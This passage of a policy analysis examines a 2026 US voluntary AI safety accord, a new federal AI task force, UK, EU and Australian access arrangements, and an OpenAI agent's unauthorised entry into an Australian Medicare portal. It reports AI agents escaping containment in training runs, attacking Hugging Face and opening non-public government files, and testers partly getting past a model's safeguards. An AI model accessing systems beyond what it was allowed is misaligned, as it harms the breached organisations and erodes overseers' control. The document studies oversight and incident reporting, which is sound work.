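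The accord's four layers leave out the 2023 promises to publish reports on models' abilities and to protect unreleased weights. A company could therefore meet all four without telling the public anything about the results.

The accord changed the government's position more than the companies'. According to Eastland, Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax earlier in September. He had an electoral reason to soften his position, because more than seven in 10 voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

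### What a clean audit would prove

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing models. It leaves the companies to set standards at their regular meetings. Each company decides how its own controls are meant to work, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended".

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training runs and its staff check the logs of 10 chosen at random. An auditor finds that they checked all 10 properly, so the control operated as intended. But if agents had escaped in five of the 1,000 runs, the sample would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of those five. To object that 10 logs are too few, the auditor would need a standard for how many are enough.

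The companies also choose their auditors and presumably pay them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage, because companies don't have to wait for the government to license auditors. But auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient. California laws signed in October address part of this problem by creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

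The FTC is the most likely enforcer, as it was for the 2023 commitments. The Cato Institute thinks this makes self-regulation somewhat enforceable, but asks which agency would decide whether controls are "robust" and whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. It also asks whether officials might use export controls to punish a company, as they did with Anthropic. The accord leaves these questions open. It is vague enough that a company that wants to do little could call weak controls robust, or an official who dislikes a company could call its strong controls inadequate.

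Victims of a runaway agent could also cite the accord in court as a standard of reasonable conduct, even against companies that never signed it. The Cato Institute notes that this would take time, because courts would first have to accept the argument.

The companies' meetings also create an antitrust risk, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may break the law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. They can more safely agree on how to test a model than on how fast to build the next one, which may help explain why the accord includes Amodei's idea of outside evaluators but not his call for a slower pace.

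### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. He has said he expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has cited the SEC's and the Federal Reserve's risk management as a model.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Kupor is a former managing partner of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

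Michael and Hegseth, who led the Pentagon's effort to exclude Anthropic as a security risk, now belong to a body that works with Anthropic to carry out the accord. Ferguson is also in an awkward position because, if a signatory broke its promises, the agency he runs would have to decide whether to act against a company his task force was working with.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI's risks and opportunities. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It is supposed to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The Force will also look at dangers to banks, energy, farming and water supplies.

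Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would treat industry as the main manager of AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, but it also reportedly raises the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty would fill a gap in the accord, which requires each company to report problems only to its own board.

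Clayton's appointment may also affect who tests models. US intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating them, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Clayton oversees those agencies, while CAISI still has no permanent director.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Both sponsor their own bills, so they have an interest in finding the Force inadequate. Still, Trump created the Force on his own and can end it the same way, or extend its term and hand its work to an agency.

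### The December meeting and its deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met representatives of the six companies and set the accord's first dates. Reuters reported the dates, citing a White House statement.

| Deadline | Step for the companies | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
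| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | "Will aim" |

The dates make the accord easier to enforce. Whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a matter of fact, while the robustness of its controls is a matter of opinion. Outsiders should be able to check the announcement of a process most easily, since announcements are public by definition. They may have to rely on the companies or the White House to learn whether the other deadlines were met.

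The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have nothing settled to audit against. A board committee that met in mid-January would have the same problem. This order would be reasonable if the auditors helped write the standards, although they would then be judging rules they had helped make. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company could write its own.

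In a press statement, the White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". This is broader than the accord, which has the auditor assess the company's controls. If the companies follow the newer wording, auditors might examine the models themselves and could object to a weak control even if it operated as intended. The broader wording may equally be loose drafting.

The two sides also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Companies and officials can evidently use these meetings to agree on what to tell the public about a new danger, as well as to discuss audits.

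### Can the companies police themselves?

Defenders of the accord can point to its speed, as defenders of the pre-release framework do. If the companies meet their first deadline, all six will have auditors three months after signing. A voluntary scheme can also change as models do. The Cato Institute adds that auditors may find a faulty process before it causes harm, and that their records would help a court decide whether an accident came from negligence or an unforeseen danger.

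OpenAI's conduct in September supports this view to some extent. It shelved a valuable product and paused training, though no law required it to. On the day of the accord, Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the September escape came after OpenAI had paused training once and restarted it, so the company had wrongly judged its controls good enough. An outside auditor, or an official with the power to keep the training run on hold, might have caught the weakness.

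Both sides can cite the FTC's inquiry. On 30 September, the day after the signing, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer, so it can't have begun over breaches of the accord. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and can demand information, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

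Defenders see the inquiry as evidence that self-policing companies are still subject to existing law. The FTC has experience with such cases. Its past actions over computer security have produced billions of dollars in settlements, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*.

Critics can reply that the FTC usually acts after the damage is done, and its job is to protect consumers. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may not directly harm consumers, and a developer that never promised the public its agents would stay contained may not have deceived anyone. The accord could help the FTC because the six companies have now made that promise in writing. At the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

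Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The text supports her objection because it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. His point about the race is the hardest for defenders to answer, because the accord doesn't require anyone to pause, and a company that pauses is therefore at a disadvantage.

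OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It would have had little reason to do so if it thought pledges were enough. Its president signed the voluntary accord less than three weeks later, but signing a pledge until a law exists is consistent with wanting one.

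OpenAI may also want a federal law for commercial reasons. States have begun to require transparency plans, reports of serious incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. One national set of rules could be cheaper to follow than many state ones. That motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to check whether a federal law would be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

A mandate would not make the auditors ready any sooner. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a blueprint for a federal framework published on OpenAI's website. It argues that the blueprint's requirements, which include third-party audits and tests for severe risks, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. The accord's audits also depend on an earlier step, because the auditors still need standards. If the six companies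 produce usable standards by the end of January, lawmakers could borrow them for the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that shares many of the accord's principles. A statute could also bind developers that never signed the accord.

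## Arrangements in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

The companies that signed the White House Accord sell their models worldwide, but American officials and courts have the most direct power over those companies. Other governments have tried different ways to get access to the models and information about them. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements and a well-regarded testing institute. The European Union has passed a law, and Australia plans to pass one because an OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites.

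### Three British memoranda

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the government and Anthropic agreed to explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. They also agreed to continue their joint research on security risks through the AI Security Institute (AISI).

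The second, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), is more tentative. OpenAI and the department agreed to look for uses of AI in government and business, but the memorandum uses "may" for almost every specific project, from education technology to new research facilities.

Google made the firmest promises, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It agreed to give British scientists priority access to its latest scientific models and the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum doesn't define "priority", which could mean access before the public, access before other governments, or only quicker help from Google's engineers. Trump's Executive Order 14409 is more specific, because it gives a number of days.

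| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore tools that help citizens use government services | Look for uses across government; may work on justice, defence and education | May lend engineers; will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Science and infrastructure | Explore scientific uses, supply-chain security and support for start-ups | Look for ways to deliver infrastructure; may join the government's AI Growth Zones | Priority access to scientific models; joint support for automated laboratories |
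| AI Security Institute | Continue joint research on capabilities and risks | May set up a new programme for sharing technical information | Priority access to frontier models; more exchange of information; joint research |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

The government promised little in return. It told Anthropic that it would put public needs, privacy and trust first, and agreed to help Google identify scientific data worth preparing for AI. All three memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding, and leave open whether the government will later buy anything. Under Google's, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for contracts.

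That clause keeps officials from openly favouring Google, but it can't remove every advantage. A company whose engineers have spent months with a department knows what the department needs, while a rival bidding for the same contract may not.

None of the memoranda requires a company to report incidents to the government. Google promised to exchange information on "emerging security risks", which might include an escaped agent, but the text sets no deadline and names no official to contact.

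### British public services that use the models

The clearest result of a memorandum is Anthropic's work on GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic says the department selected it to help build and pilot an assistant that gives people tailored advice, starting with how to find work, training and support. The company says the project builds on the February memorandum.

Other uses began before the relevant memorandum, so they can't be attributed to it. When OpenAI signed its memorandum in July 2025, officials were already using its GPT-4o model in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. According to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, Consult does in minutes what takes officials weeks, and leaves important decisions to experts. The announcement did not include an error rate. If Consult misfiles an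 unusual objection, the people making the decision might not see it.

Civil servants also had Redbox, a tool for summarising and redrafting documents. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that month that users could choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google did not sign its memorandum until five months later. Having a choice of models makes it easy to switch suppliers, but all three suppliers are American (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed the memorandum). ITPro noted that the government's use of AI had so far depended on companies based in the United States, despite a minister's promise to give British firms a fair chance at contracts.

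### How the AI Security Institute gets its models

Like CAISI in Washington, the institute depends on developers' consent. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of cooperation, including tests of frontier models, before the December 2025 agreement. A separate research memorandum, signed at the same time, adds shared data, joint publications and joint projects. One project studies whether people can spot a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Another studies AI's effect on economic activity.

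A one-off test of a finished model shows the institute what the model does. Through shared research with the model's developers, the institute may also learn how they trained it and which warning signs they look for. But researchers who depend on a company for data and joint papers have a reason to stay on good terms with it, which could make them slower to criticise it in public.

In May 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack that it had given Mythos Preview. Each model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Britain's access let its officials compare products from two rival companies more credibly than either company could have done itself.

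However, two models with equal scores may not be equally able. A model that succeeds 15% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring exactly three out of ten, and a model that succeeds half the time has about a 12% chance. The institute would need many more attempts to tell two such models apart. The result is still enough for officials to warn British companies that a second developer can now build a model of this kind.

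The institute's role in release decisions is advisory. When its testers got partly past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within about two days, they could report the weakness, but the institute's memorandum with Anthropic did not oblige the company to fix it or delay the launch. Developers still have a reason to listen, because they would rather learn of a flaw from the institute than from an attacker.

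### Europe's offer of Mythos

At first Anthropic didn't give European institutions Mythos Preview. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the company decided this while the White House was worried about sharing the model more widely. OpenAI had given EU authorities its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a few days earlier. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in the same article that giving such models to selected users creates a bottleneck that could harm Europe's technological sovereignty.

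The contrast with OpenAI put pressure on Anthropic. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected partners.

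Under the reported arrangement, the model was to go to ENISA, not the Commission. The Commission confirmed the same day only that it had held productive meetings about "possible future access", according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU sources* added that the two sides still had to agree on terms that would keep the model secure.

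Eleven days after Bloomberg's report, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), an advisory body's note, called this a significant step towards making it normal to cut off foreign users. On 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted its last restrictions, the European Commission said Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission planned to "intensify" the talks.

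The American restrictions may explain part of the delay. But Anthropic and the Commission had not yet agreed on terms when the restrictions began, so ENISA might have waited until July even without them.

### What the Commission can demand since August

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models that a company places on the European market, wherever the company is based. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules through its AI Office. Before then, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once those powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP.

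Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and demand technical access for that purpose. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

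The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives false information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Fable 5 in June.

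These powers don't obviously give ENISA what it was seeking. An evaluator under Article 92 examines a model to find out whether it is dangerous or breaks the rules, whereas a member of Project Glasswing uses the model to find flaws in its own software. The Commission could therefore win the right to inspect Mythos but still need Anthropic's agreement to scan a European power company's systems with it.

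Anthropic could also argue that it had never placed a restricted model on the European market. That argument would be strong if no European customer had received the model, but weaker if European companies used it through Glasswing, because the Act counts free supply as well as sales. And if Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, the Commission has a good case for examining the underlying model without its safeguards, which is the same model as Mythos 5.

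The Commission's powers still affect the negotiations. In the spring, Anthropic lost some goodwill by refusing a meeting. Since August, ignoring a formal request could lead to a large fine, so the company has a reason to offer reasonable access before the Commission formally requests it. The Commission also has a reason to negotiate, because a contested request could take months to resolve, and the model might be out of date by the time the Commission won. Article 91 lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before sending a request.

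### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, without Australia's knowledge, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, while searching for Australian health data during an evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the date as 19 June, Australian time. The agent also accessed three other government systems that month, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

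OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar account and called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, though he thought an intrusion elsewhere could have more serious consequences.

OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). About a week earlier, Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, without mentioning the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

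Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, and Altman declined to appear. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. This is believable, since companies often investigate before they alert anyone, but the government could have used even a partial warning to check its other websites.

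Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government therefore depended on the company to report the breach honestly as well as quickly. A company that kept quiet might have avoided the apology, the hearing and months of bad publicity.

### What the existing agreements said about notice

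Australia had signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, about eleven weeks before the breach. The two sides agreed to hold technical exchanges about new capabilities and risks, including with Australia's AI Safety Institute (Australian Government, 2026). The memorandum has no clause on incidents and states that neither side intends it to have legal effect. Australia signed a parallel memorandum with Microsoft on 23 April (Australian Government, 2026).

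A similar agreement with OpenAI would therefore have made little difference. At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to develop its own standard, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions "so we are not making all these decisions".

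Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government system. This is reassuring about the cases its search could detect, but Australian officials can't repeat the search because only Anthropic has the transcripts.

### What has changed since the breach

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that the company had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI has promised to notify victims before it fully understands what happened, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

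The New South Wales case is the best evidence that these changes work, because OpenAI noticed the intrusion and reported it quickly. But it happened in the weeks when OpenAI was under the most pressure to behave well. The company could become slower again once public attention fades, and no Australian law yet prevents that.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had commissioned in September. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny, tells the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese has gone further, saying he plans a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. Reuters reported that the mandatory protections would be part of a bill due in 2027. The government is considering six duties, including rapid notification of incidents and independent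 evaluation of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Bot Mutiny.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the intrusion. It learned of the breach sometime in August, so it was unaware for 44 to 74 of those days and then waited another 10 to 40. If a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard between one and about five weeks earlier, but still at least 47 days after the intrusion. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents more closely. The duty to maintain security controls throughout development, which is also on the government's list, might do that.

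The review also recommended considering protection for companies that report promptly, modelled on existing rules that limit how Australian officials may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. Companies will report more if their reports can't easily become evidence against them. The protection should probably be narrow, though, because a developer could otherwise escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it promptly.

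A more severe proposal would create a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the intrusion. That requirement is the main difficulty with applying ordinary hacking laws to an agent. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the people in charge should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

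The hard part would be deciding which steps were reasonable. In the Medicare case, a prosecutor could point out that OpenAI added real-time alarms within weeks of the scandal, so it could presumably have added them by June. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen such an intrusion before. That defence is much weaker for incidents after the Hugging Face attack in July.

OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties for the breach itself. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law. But the federal police said they weren't investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a court would have found one.

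### What a government can get from a company abroad

| | Access for testing | Use of a restricted model | Notice of an incident | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary; Google has promised priority | No promise in the memoranda | No clause in the memoranda | The government can end the cooperation or buy elsewhere |
| European Union | The Commission can demand it | Offered to ENISA, but not working on 1 July | A legal duty for serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
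| Australia | Voluntary exchanges; a duty is under consideration | The government tells agencies they don't need it | At the company's discretion; a duty is planned | No specific penalty until a new law passes |

Britain has had the most useful access so far, despite having the least legal power, because developers want what its skilled testing team offers. Such a team takes years to build, and most countries can't copy it. Australia is setting up its own institute and agreed in May 2026 to share information and testing practices with the British one, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia could learn a lot that way, but the British institute may not be free to share what companies have told it in confidence.

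Of the three, only the EU can already punish a developer's refusal to cooperate. But the Medicare case exposes a gap in its reporting rules. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Act defines these mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure or violated fundamental rights. If an agent opened a few files of general statistics in a European ministry, the incident might not meet this definition. Australia could avoid this gap by defining a reportable incident by what the agent did. The review's wording, which mentions "misaligned behaviour" and near misses, suggests this approach.

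Australia has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic even without a law, because both are waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres where they would be the main customers for computing power. The government can ask for better behaviour while they wait, but it will have less leverage once it grants approval, and ministers who want the investment may not push hard.

Governments can also reduce what they need from developers. Australia's Home Affairs Department told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should instead follow the country's existing cybersecurity guidance, iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported. The advice is sensible for an agency that is behind on basic security, since Mythos would mostly give it a longer list of flaws to fix. It is less convincing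 for an agency that writes its own software, because an attacker with a better model might find the flaws in that software first.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia cannot count on getting a model that the US government has restricted. If the US Commerce Department imposed another order like the one in June, and the European Commission demanded access to the same model, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them. It would probably obey the Commerce Department, because violating the order would risk criminal penalties, and ask the Commission to wait for a licence. The Commission would then have to negotiate with the US government as well as with Anthropic.
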